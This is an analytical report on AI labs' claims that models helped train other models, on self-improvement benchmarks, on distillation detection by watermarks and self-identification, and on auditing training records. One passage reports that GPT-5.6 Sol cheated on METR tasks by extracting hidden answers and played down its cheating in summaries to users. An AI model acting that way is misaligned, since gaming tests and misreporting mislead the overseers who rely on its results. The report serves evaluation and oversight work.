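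The presenter's two descriptions differ. Post-training a model can take many runs, while kicking off a job means starting one. The second description doesn't establish whether that run produced the Luna that OpenAI released, or whether people trained the model further afterwards.

According to The Decoder, the prompt, which OpenAI had partly redacted, told Sol to work out which training configurations to use, choose the GPUs, start the training script and check that the run was working properly. These tasks are all part of operating a training run. The description doesn't mention Sol choosing the training data, grading answers, acting as a teacher or devising a method.

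Two days after the launch, an OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, narrowed the claim further. He said most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had not come up with a complete recipe. Its task was to adapt that setup to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that without Sol, the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, or about four person-weeks. On stage, the researcher Kathy Shi had said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done it.

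Liu's account is more reliable because it is more specific and makes Sol's achievement smaller, which an employee has little reason to do unless it is true. His time estimate is weaker evidence, since nobody measured how long the researchers would have taken. The work is not trivial, because a smaller model usually needs a different learning rate and a different way of splitting the computation across processors, and a mistake can waste an expensive run. But if the existing configuration included the data and the rewards, as it normally would, people had already made most of the decisions that shape how Luna behaves.

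The evidence supports the claim that Sol adapted an existing setup to a smaller model, started a run and checked that it was working. OpenAI has not said how many attempts this took, whether anyone corrected Sol, or how Luna would have scored if people had run the job. Answering those questions would require the company's internal records, which a later section discusses.

### How the claim grew

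Some later accounts credited Sol with much more. One is TMTPost's *GPT-5.6背后最恐怖的真相，AI已经开始自我进化了* ("The most frightening truth behind GPT-5.6: AI has begun to evolve itself"), an article by an outside contributor to a Chinese technology site. It attributes the claim to an OpenAI technical document and has Sol writing the launch script, although the prompt only told Sol to launch one. It then adds four larger jobs:

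- selecting Luna's training data;
- designing and running experiments, up to hundreds a day;
- acting as Luna's teacher in distillation;
- writing tests, finding Luna's weaknesses and changing the training in response.

TMTPost attributes these to technical details that OpenAI disclosed, but doesn't name a document. The first two are hard to reconcile with Liu's account. The third is plausible, since companies often distil a small model from a large one, but it would be a separate claim needing its own evidence. OpenAI's launch post mentions running experiments and optimising training recipes, but it lists them as skills that the company tests and doesn't connect them with Luna.

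A researcher wrote the prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a shorter retelling, DoNews' *GPT-5.6 Sol实现自主后训练，RSI指标超前代16.2%* (2026), says that Sol produced the instructions automatically and then carried them out. The news brief has a notice that an AI model generated it. Sol scored 57.9 on OpenAI's self-improvement index and its predecessor scored 41.7. That is a lead of 16.2 points, or 39%, but the headline gives it as 16.2%.

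### The self-improvement index

OpenAI calls this measure its RSI Index. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain makes the next one easier. The launch post gives the index and four test scores. The plain averages in the table are calculated from those four scores.

| Test | Task | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Fix real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
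| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | 9.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small base model | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| Plain average of the four | | 47.3 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| RSI Index | | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

The index is more than 10 points above the plain average of the four tests for every model, so OpenAI must calculate it differently. Unequal weights cannot explain the difference. Luna is 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the index, but it trails on every test except debugging, where it leads by 0.8. A weighted average could match both models' index values only by giving debugging about 80% of the weight. Terra would then score more than 58, but its published index is 56.3.

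The system card lists a fifth test that is missing from the launch table. MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 machine-learning problems, many of them from public competitions, and ranks each solution against a set of strong ones. Including it with equal weight doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because Luna would need to score 105% on it. OpenAI may have weighted the five tests unequally, rescaled some scores or included tests that it did not list. Neither the launch post nor the card's self-improvement section gives the formula.

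The missing formula makes little difference for Sol, which leads GPT-5.5 by 17.2 points on the plain average and 16.2 on the index. It matters more for Luna, which is level with GPT-5.5 on the index but 4 points behind on the plain average.

The individual scores are more informative than the index. Terra, which cost half as much as Sol to use at launch, scored higher on both tests that involve training a language model. The launch table gives no margins of error, and the 1.2-point difference on PostTrainBench Lite could easily be due to chance. Sol's overall lead over Terra comes mostly from writing low-level code. The scores are good evidence that Sol and Terra both improved on GPT-5.5, but not that Sol is especially good at training other models.

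The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the agent saves:

(baseline time − new time) / baseline time

If the original run took 60 minutes, it would take about 54 minutes at Sol's score and about 51 at Terra's. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would shorten the run to about 17 minutes. OpenAI also cautions that this small setup does not show that a model can design and operate training runs at the scale of its leading models.

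PostTrainBench Lite is the closest of the tests to the Luna job. It uses three of the original benchmark's four base models and four of its seven tests, and gives the agent five hours on one H100 instead of ten. The score for each pairing of model and test is the share of the gap between the base model and the official version that the agent closes, limited to the range 0 to 1. Sol's 50.3% means it closed about half of the gap on average. This figure cannot be compared with the 23.2% that the original benchmark's best agent scored in March, because the original reports weighted test scores instead.

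In this test the agent must devise its own recipe, and OpenAI says its models often fall back on a narrow set of strategies. They do not yet reliably design and carry out full recipes across different base models and goals. This is consistent with Liu's account of Luna, in which Sol had a recipe to start from.

### Why Sol could still be below "High"

The system card rates all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In its April 2025 version, a model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

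The Luna claim and this rating can both be true. The threshold concerns the effect on every researcher's work, whereas the Luna run was a single job with most of the configuration already in place. A mid-career engineer would also be expected to build a new setup when none existed. Sol still failed almost a third of the debugging tasks, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days. In The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

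Outsiders cannot easily check the rating, though. The text of the self-improvement section doesn't give the test score that would count as High or discuss the Luna run as evidence for or against that rating. OpenAI also has reasons to describe the same model differently in the two places, since an impressive claim helps a product launch and a High rating requires safeguards. The two statements may both be true, but these incentives are a reason to want to see the method behind the rating.

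An outside evaluation helps only a little in checking the claim. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested Sol before release and published its summary on 26 June, two weeks before the Luna claim. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. The list of what OpenAI provided does not include records of Luna's training. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. According to the system card, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The threshold for that is much higher than for High, so a model could reach High and still get the same verdict.

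On METR's software tasks, Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The system card also describes a test in which UK AISI gave models machine-learning tasks and told them to aim for impossibly good scores. In its summaries for the user, Sol often omitted or played down what it had called cheating in its reasoning. There is no evidence that Sol did anything similar with Luna, but the prompt had Sol verify its own run, so its report that the run went well would be weak evidence without a separate check.

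OpenAI did not repeat the self-improvement tests when it updated Sol and Luna in August, so the August rating rests on the July tests. In its document on the updates, OpenAI explains that the new Sol performed much like the July version on several other tests, and that the company had already considered Sol below High.

### Other announcements

Companies have used similar language for quite different jobs. In February OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself" because the team used it to monitor and debug its own training run. Other claims concern the software that runs a finished model, and improving that software makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't train any model. The newsletter natural20 reports, in *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been*, that OpenAI said GPT-5.5 wrote new code for dividing work between processors and so sped up text generation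 by more than 20%. In July OpenAI likewise credited Sol with autonomously "landing several" efficiency gains.

In September OpenAI made two broader claims. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

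The table sets these claims beside Anthropic's August experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.

| Claim | What the model did | What people did | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex helped to create itself | Monitored and debugged the run, proposed fixes | Directed the research | The company's description |
| GPT-5.5 improved the system that serves it | Analysed weeks of traffic, wrote new code | Not stated | A speed gain of more than 20% |
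| Sol post-trained Luna | Adapted a setup, started and checked a run | Wrote the prompt; most of the configuration already existed | A redacted prompt and an employee's estimate of time saved |
| Sonnet 5 improved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 | Wrote and tested more than 50 data sets | Fixed the training method and the measure of success | Audit scores, with the released model for comparison |
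| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Carried out well-defined research tasks | Set priorities, judged results, stepped in when needed | The company's measurements of its own agents |
| Other models supervised Astra's training | Not specified | Not stated | A statement at the launch |

Anthropic's claim is the easiest to assess because the company names the model's task and reports a result that readers can compare with ordinary training. The claim's weakness, described earlier, is that Sonnet 5's target was the same kind of audit used to measure its success.

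The Astra claim is the hardest to interpret, because "supervising" could mean grading answers, checking the run for technical faults or watching for misbehaviour. The section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't explain the term. The card describes a system that monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company for misaligned behaviour and alerts people who can stop the work, but it doesn't specify whether this is the supervision OpenAI meant. Whether the word "first" is accurate depends entirely on what counts as a significant role, since InstructGPT's reward model and Codex had both done jobs of this kind before.

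The research intern claim comes with a definition and some evidence about human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still choose what its research focuses on and which results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Anthropic's statement from June seems to suggest the opposite, but the two companies may be describing much the same arrangement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that its people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, and that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. If an agent makes a hundred choices about which experiment to run next and a person makes five about which project to fund, people have made under 5% of the decisions but may have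 determined most of what matters. Such a percentage means little until the company says what it counts as a decision and how it weighs large decisions against small ones.

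## Testing a model for traces of another model

A company that has trained its model on a competitor's answers is unlikely to disclose it, so outsiders have to look for traces in the finished model, usually by sending it prompts and studying the answers. The weakest evidence is an answer that gives another model's name as its own. The strongest is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in one model's text that can carry over to a model trained on it.

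### Models that give another model's name

The test is to ask a model "Who are you?" many times with no system prompt, because system prompts often include the model's name. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?* tested 190 models with eight such questions in eight languages, five times each. It excluded services that secretly add a system prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the name in each answer.

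About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A single screenshot of a model using the wrong name is therefore almost no evidence of distillation. Claude models have introduced themselves as Alibaba's Qwen in Chinese and as DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. The web contains a lot of text by and about AI models, so a model can learn another model's name without being distilled from it.

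A wrong name is better evidence when the model gives the same one consistently. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95–100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name more often, in 88% of its answers, but used more than a dozen different names. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that Kimi K2.5 named another model in 39% of its answers. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert attributes such answers to fine-tuning on a closed model's text, especially its reasoning, because the model being trained learns to predict the closed model's recurring phrases.

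Evidence from a model's answers about its own name can disappear quickly. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* reports that on 17 July, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, researchers asked the model its name ten times and it answered "Claude" four times. With so few runs, the true rate could have been between 17% and 69%. Three days later the model answered "Kimi" all ten times. If the rate had still been 40%, the chance of ten answers without a "Claude" would have been 0.6%, and the researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. A developer can also replace the teacher's name throughout the data before training, so a model that always gets its own name right may still have been trained on another model's outputs.

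The same researchers describe tests by Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the beginning of Kimi K3's answer and let the model finish it. The model produced dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". But Claude models never use these names for themselves, so K3 may have learned them from code or documentation rather than from Claude's answers.

### Similar wording and reasoning

Another approach is to give several models the same prompts and count characteristic expressions. It needs only the models' text, but it also needs a control, since most assistants share some habits. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* includes these counts, from prompts that tempted the models to lie:

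| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be direct with you" or similar | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude, but by these counts its writing is not much like Claude's. Its use of dashes matches GPT-5.2's. Greenblatt found that K3 described its values much as Claude does, while its hidden reasoning was closer in style to OpenAI's models. The researchers chose the expressions by hand, and nobody has measured how often counts like these would wrongly suggest that a model was trained on another model's output.

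Comparing personalities is even less specific, because developers train most assistants towards the same helpful character. On seven of eight personality measures, Kimi K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6, but GLM 5.2 was almost as close.

The researchers also told each model that it was Claude, to see whether a hidden Claude persona would appear. Kimi K3's style barely changed. GLM 5.2 began using the "direct with you" phrase in 42% of its answers, but it also used "I appreciate" in 61%, compared with 1% for the real Sonnet. GLM had apparently learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style, which it could have learned as easily from text about Claude as from Claude's own text.

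*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that methods that look for similar outputs are not always reliable. Two models can produce similar outputs because they learned from the same public data or had the same teacher. A developer can also hide a real connection by rewording the teacher's answers before training on them.

### Statistical provenance tests

A provenance test defines a match in advance, so testers can estimate how often an unrelated model would pass. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether a suspect model is the same as a source model or derived from it. The source model's owner uses that model's next-token probabilities to design probes, sends them to the suspect and reads only the text it returns. The method assumes that the suspect's developer doesn't recognise the probes and change the answers.

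*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) looks for a fingerprint in a model's answers on one subject, school arithmetic. The researchers trained students on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, varied how many were about arithmetic, then asked each student 100 arithmetic questions. A student counted as a match if at least 22 of its answers showed the fingerprint.

| Arithmetic examples in the 1,000 | Answers with the fingerprint, out of 100 |
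|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 800 | 93 |

Fifty examples were enough for a clear match. But the student in the first row had also learned entirely from the same teacher, only on other subjects, and the test missed it completely. None of the students showed the fingerprint on general questions. This is some evidence against false alarms, but it does not replace testing many unrelated models.

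### How a student inherits a watermark

A language model usually chooses at random among several plausible next tokens. After "The weather today was cold and", it could choose "grey" or "overcast". A watermark replaces the random numbers used for this choice with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would use such a method, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

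A student model trained on watermarked text learns some of the watermark's preferences for certain tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) called this "radioactivity" and showed that it can be used to detect training on another model's outputs. Without a watermark, the paper found, detection is difficult in realistic conditions.

The arithmetic is easiest for a simple watermark in which the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the teacher slightly favours one half. A model that never learned from the teacher should choose favoured tokens about half of the time. If g of n tokens are favoured, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

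z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose a suspect model writes 1,000 tokens and 560 of them are ones the watermark favours. An unrelated model would average 500, with a standard deviation of √1000 / 2 = 15.8, so z = 60/15.8 = 3.8. It would score that high about once in 12,000 tests. The same 56% of 100 tokens gives z = 1.2, which is very weak evidence, while 52% of 10,000 tokens gives z = 4. An auditor can therefore detect a faint watermark by collecting more text.

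The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent. If the model repeats a phrase 20 times, a chance match in that phrase would count 20 times, so auditors count each combination of context and token only once. They also have to choose the key before looking at the text, because somebody who tries 12,000 keys should expect one result this good by chance.

If those conditions hold, 560 out of 1,000 is strong evidence that the suspect's text is connected to the key, but it doesn't show how the connection arose. The developer may have bought the teacher's answers, used a dataset someone else built from them, or collected them from public web pages without knowing their origin. The suspect service might also be passing its users' questions to the teacher and returning the replies. The 56% is not the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and it doesn't show that the data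 improved the student.

Only the owner of the key, or somebody the owner trusts with it, can run this test.

### Current detection rates

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, found that counting favoured tokens often fails on a distilled student. They developed a different test, which also needs only the suspect's text:

1. **Reference text.** The owner has the teacher answer 512 prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used for the public service.
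2. **Suspect's text.** The auditor sends the suspect 1,900 other prompts on the same subject and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million in total.
3. **Comparison.** For each collection of text, the auditor calculates how the weights of a small model, which has not been trained on watermarked text, would have to change to make that text more probable. The auditor removes the kinds of change that text from ordinary models also calls for, and measures how similar the suspect's remainder is to the remainder for each key.
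4. **Ranking.** The p-value is (1 + the number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000.

If the real key beats every decoy, p is 0.001. Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 students, which they made by training 24 models of up to 8.2 billion weights on a teacher's mathematical reasoning. The table gives the share of students detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The watermark is harder to detect when each choice depends on more of the preceding tokens.

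| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | Counting favoured tokens | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

The new test did better on a watermark from the SynthID family, which includes Claude's. With three preceding tokens, it detected 78% of 50 students, while counting detected 4%. All 50 students came from the same 3-billion-weight model.

Much of what developers normally do weakens the test. The following results are for the same 3-billion-weight model, with three preceding tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%. Guessing would give a true-positive rate of 1% as well.

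| Conditions | Students detected |
|---|---|
| All training text watermarked, no further training | 99% |
| Teacher's text sampled with less randomness (temperature 0.5) | 51% |
| At most 10% of the training text watermarked | About 1% |
| Later reinforcement learning | 93–100% |
| Later fine-tuning on unwatermarked reasoning | 1% |

The auditor also has to guess which subject the student model was trained on. In another set of runs, the test detected 83% of students when it used the same kind of mathematics as their training data, 10% when it used school arithmetic and 4% when it used code. Rewording the teacher's text before training also hid the watermark.

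The result for small amounts of watermarked text conflicts with earlier work. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports p-values of about 1 in 100,000 from a model's text alone when at least 10% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. The two studies used different watermarks and training setups, and 10% of the data in Chang and colleagues' experiments was only 190 examples.

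These limits matter in practice because fine-tuning on a closed model's answers is usually an early step in post-training. If later steps include fine-tuning on a lot of unwatermarked text, they may hide the watermark from anyone who sees only the fine-tuned model's answers.

An auditor with the weights can do much better. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a test that feeds the original training text to the student and records which token the student assigns the highest probability at each position. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning reduced the detection rate of their own test to 1%, but a test of this kind still detected 95% of the students. It requires the text the student learned from, which an outsider would rarely have, though a provider that has kept its conversations with suspicious accounts might have some of it. The weights of some models are available to any auditor, because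 several Chinese developers publish theirs.

A test's false-positive rate also needs checking against the right control. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) built a watermark into a model's weights and found that it transferred to a student trained on 40,000 passages the model had written. But students trained on text from an unwatermarked copy of the model also tested positive slightly more often than the intended 1%, so the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold.

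A text watermark cannot mark a teacher model that only provides scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) addresses this by hiding a code in a judge model's scores. Models trained on those scores developed detectable habits in how they laid out answers and approached problems, although they received no text from the judge. The mark remained detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

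### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewriting politically sensitive answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
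| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also cited IP addresses and reports from industry partners. The evidence is about who sent the prompts, and the announcement reports no test of the companies' models. It also leaves out the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The most telling detail is that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which suggests a deliberate effort to collect the best available answers.

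More accusations followed:

- In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.
- In July, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).
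- On 8 September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports their claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.
- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

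China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the ministry says that the American claims "lack any actual evidence" and ignore how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. It adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. This doesn't answer the specific charge of using fake accounts to get around a provider's restrictions, though it may be true of distillation in general.

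The larger dispute is over how much distillation contributed. The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The published figures are not enough to support a claim that strong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to confirm that Kimi K3 had been distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

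Lambert's argument that the samples were too few to matter much fits DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges better than MiniMax's 13 million. But the number of exchanges overstates the number of training examples when an agent needs many exchanges to finish one task. At 50 exchanges per task, Moonshot's 3.4 million would come to 68,000 completed tasks.

Watermarks are unlikely to settle the earlier cases. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises marking from launch only for models released in the EU from 2 August 2026, with older models to follow. Kimi K3 was already public by then. Even for later models, Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because code leaves fewer free choices. Coding was a main target of two of the three campaigns Anthropic described in February.

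The account records are reasonable evidence that people connected to these companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale, though the public has to take Anthropic's word for the details. The Kimi models have repeatedly called themselves Claude, which is consistent with training on those answers. Neither piece of evidence shows how much worse the models would have been without Claude's answers.

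### Who ran the training

These tests all look for a teacher's influence on what a student writes, so they can reveal a model that wrote training examples and sometimes one that graded answers. They cannot identify who started the training run or chose the method. If OpenAI had watermarked GPT-5.6 Sol's text and an auditor found the watermark in Luna's output, that would be evidence that Luna had learned from Sol's text, but engineers could still have selected that text and made every decision about the training.

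Sol could have set up and started the training job without Luna training on any text Sol wrote. In that case, every test in this section could miss Sol's involvement even if OpenAI's claim is true. The evidence would be in OpenAI's job logs and the record of Sol's commands.

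## Auditing the training from inside the company

An auditor with access to a company's records can reconstruct how people and AI agents produced a model, instead of inferring it from the model's answers. To confirm that an AI agent did a stated part of the training, the auditor has to find out which choices went into the run, who or what made each one, and how much the agent's choices affected the result.

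### Records to ask for

Five kinds of evidence cover most of this, and each has gaps that another can partly fill.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts, including prompts, commands and the replies to them | What people asked for, and which options the agent considered | Instructions that people gave elsewhere |
| Changes to configuration files | Which settings differ from an earlier run, and which account changed them | Whose idea the change was |
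| Logs from the job scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors | Every run that started, failed or stopped, and the computing it used | The reasons for starting or stopping it |
| Records of human interventions | When people corrected, restarted or overruled the agent | Informal help, and options people ruled out beforehand |
| A comparison run by people | How well the job would have gone without the agent | Small differences, if each version ran only once |

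Auditors need the prompt to tell which settings the agent chose itself. If an engineer tells the agent to use a learning rate of 0.00002 and stop after two passes over the data, the engineer has made both decisions. An auditor who read only the configuration history would wrongly credit them to the agent.

The scheduler's log protects against selective reporting. A company could produce the transcript of one successful run and leave out eleven others in which an engineer had to step in. The log would show all twelve, provided that neither the agent nor its operators can edit it.

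The company has to arrange to collect some of this evidence before the run begins. If the agent works under an engineer's login, the logs will show one account making every change, and nobody can tell afterwards which changes were the agent's. The agent's own summary of its work is a poor substitute for this evidence, as the tests of Sol for cheating showed.

### An invented case

Suppose a company announces that its agent post-trained a new small model. The auditor lists 60 decisions from the records, such as which data sets, reward and learning rate to use and which checkpoint to keep. The company copied 45 of them from an earlier run, the agent made 10, and people made 5.

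| Statement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's share of all decisions | 10/60 | 17% |
| The agent's share of the new decisions | 10/15 | 67% |
| Decisions without human input during this run | (45 + 10)/60 | 92% |
| Decisions that people made, now or in the earlier run | (45 + 5)/60 | 83% |

The last row assumes that people made all 45 copied decisions. In that case, all four statements are true, and a company could pick whichever suits it. "92% without human input" is the most misleading, because most of that figure comes from settings nobody reconsidered. The fairest short description is probably that the agent made 10 of the 15 new decisions and reused 45 old ones.

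An agent can also decide to keep an old setting. If the transcript shows that the agent tested three batch sizes and returned to the original, the auditor should count the batch size as the agent's choice. If the agent never considered the batch size, the auditor should credit whoever set it first.

The percentages also depend on how finely the auditor divides the work. Suppose one of the agent's 10 decisions was a learning-rate schedule with five numbers in it. Counting each number separately raises the agent's total to 14 out of 64, or 22%, and its share of the new decisions to 74%. The auditor should therefore choose the counting rule before seeing who made each decision.

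The auditor can trace a random sample instead of all 60 decisions. If the company had credited seven of the 60 to the wrong party, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those seven about 95% of the time.

Counting decisions doesn't show which ones mattered. The five human decisions might include the base model, the reward and the budget, which could easily matter more than everything the agent chose. The company can get a better idea by training the model three times, once with the old settings, once with the agent's 10 decisions, and once with engineers making those 10 decisions themselves. If the scores on a held-out test are 58, 61 and 62, the agent's choices gained 3 points over the old settings and the engineers' gained 4.

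Those figures need repeat runs. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4. The engineers' 1-point lead over the agent could then easily be chance, and the agent's 3-point gain would be only about two standard errors. Repeating the runs on a smaller model takes less compute, but the best settings may differ at full size. A fair comparison also requires that the engineers not see the agent's choices first and that they get as many attempts as it had. Anthropic's comparison with 28 researchers did not meet the second condition.

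OpenAI has published no such count or comparison for Sol and Luna.

### Proofs of training

An auditor who reads these records still has to trust that they belong to the model the company released. Proofs of training are meant to let the auditor check that they do.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the best-known version, proof-of-learning, in 2021. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the training data. The developer also commits to this record by giving the verifier its hash, a short string calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so the developer cannot rewrite the record later without the verifier being able to tell.

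The verifier then picks an interval, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The interval passes if

‖ recomputed weights − recorded weights ‖ ≤ δ

where δ is a small tolerance. The verifier needs it because different processors round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow over many steps.

Recomputing every interval would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks a sample. As with spot checks of a judge's labels, 29 random checks will very probably find a fake if a tenth of the intervals are fake, but have only a 3% chance if one in 1,000 is. A developer may need only one fake interval, because it could train two unrelated models and claim that the first turned into the second during that interval. Jia and colleagues' verifier therefore concentrates on the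 intervals where the weights changed most.

Storing checkpoints is expensive too. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint usually requires the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, which together take roughly 12 bytes per weight. For a model with 30 billion weights, that is about 360 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 360 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints.

The tolerance also makes forgery possible. In 2022 Zhang, Liu and colleagues worked backwards from a finished model, inventing intermediate checkpoints and slightly altering data points until each interval passed the check. Forging the proof took much less computation than the real training.

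*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifts the question from whether somebody did the work to which data produced the weights. It defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any protocol that can convince a verifier of the answer, and adds two checks to the recomputation.

The developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the order of the data. This prevents the developer from searching afterwards for random choices that make a false record fit.

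The other check uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on. Suppose that between two checkpoints the model's average error falls by 0.05 on the data listed for that interval, but by only 0.02 on similar data listed for later. The extra drop is evidence that the model trained on the listed data during that interval. If the two drops are the same, the record is probably false. This check requires fairly little computing, because running a model on a text takes about a third as much as training on it, and a sample of the data is enough.

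In 2023, Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from work on proof-of-learning, but an attacker who knows the new checks can design around them. Evidence that the model trained on the listed data also doesn't show that it trained on nothing else, which matters for post-training. A few hundred extra examples among a million would barely affect the overfitting check, and their effect on the weights might fall within δ. Yet small data sets can change behaviour a great deal, as Claude Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples did for an early version of Opus 4.8.

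In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled the rounding so that three different Nvidia processors produced identical weights, which removes the need for a tolerance for rounding differences. They did this for models of up to 117 million weights. The same year, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built Kaizen, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that lets a verifier confirm that each training step followed from the committed data without seeing the data or the weights. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing one took 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and the language models that companies release have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as that network.

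Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the model generates its own training text during training. Either the developer has to record every sampled answer and its reward, or the verifier has to repeat the sampling and grading. If the grader was another company's model that has since been withdrawn, the verifier can check how the recorded rewards changed the weights, but not whether that model produced them.

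### Why a proof does not identify the decision-maker

These methods verify data and computation, not who made each decision. A learning rate of 0.00002 produces the same configuration file, hash and weights whether an agent or an engineer typed it. In the invented case, even a perfect proof of the run would still pass if the company credited all 10 of the agent's decisions to people, or all 60 decisions to the agent.

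Digital signatures help a little. The agent's account can sign each change it makes, and the signature proves that somebody with the account's key approved the change. The signature doesn't rule out that an engineer pasted a finished configuration into the agent's session.

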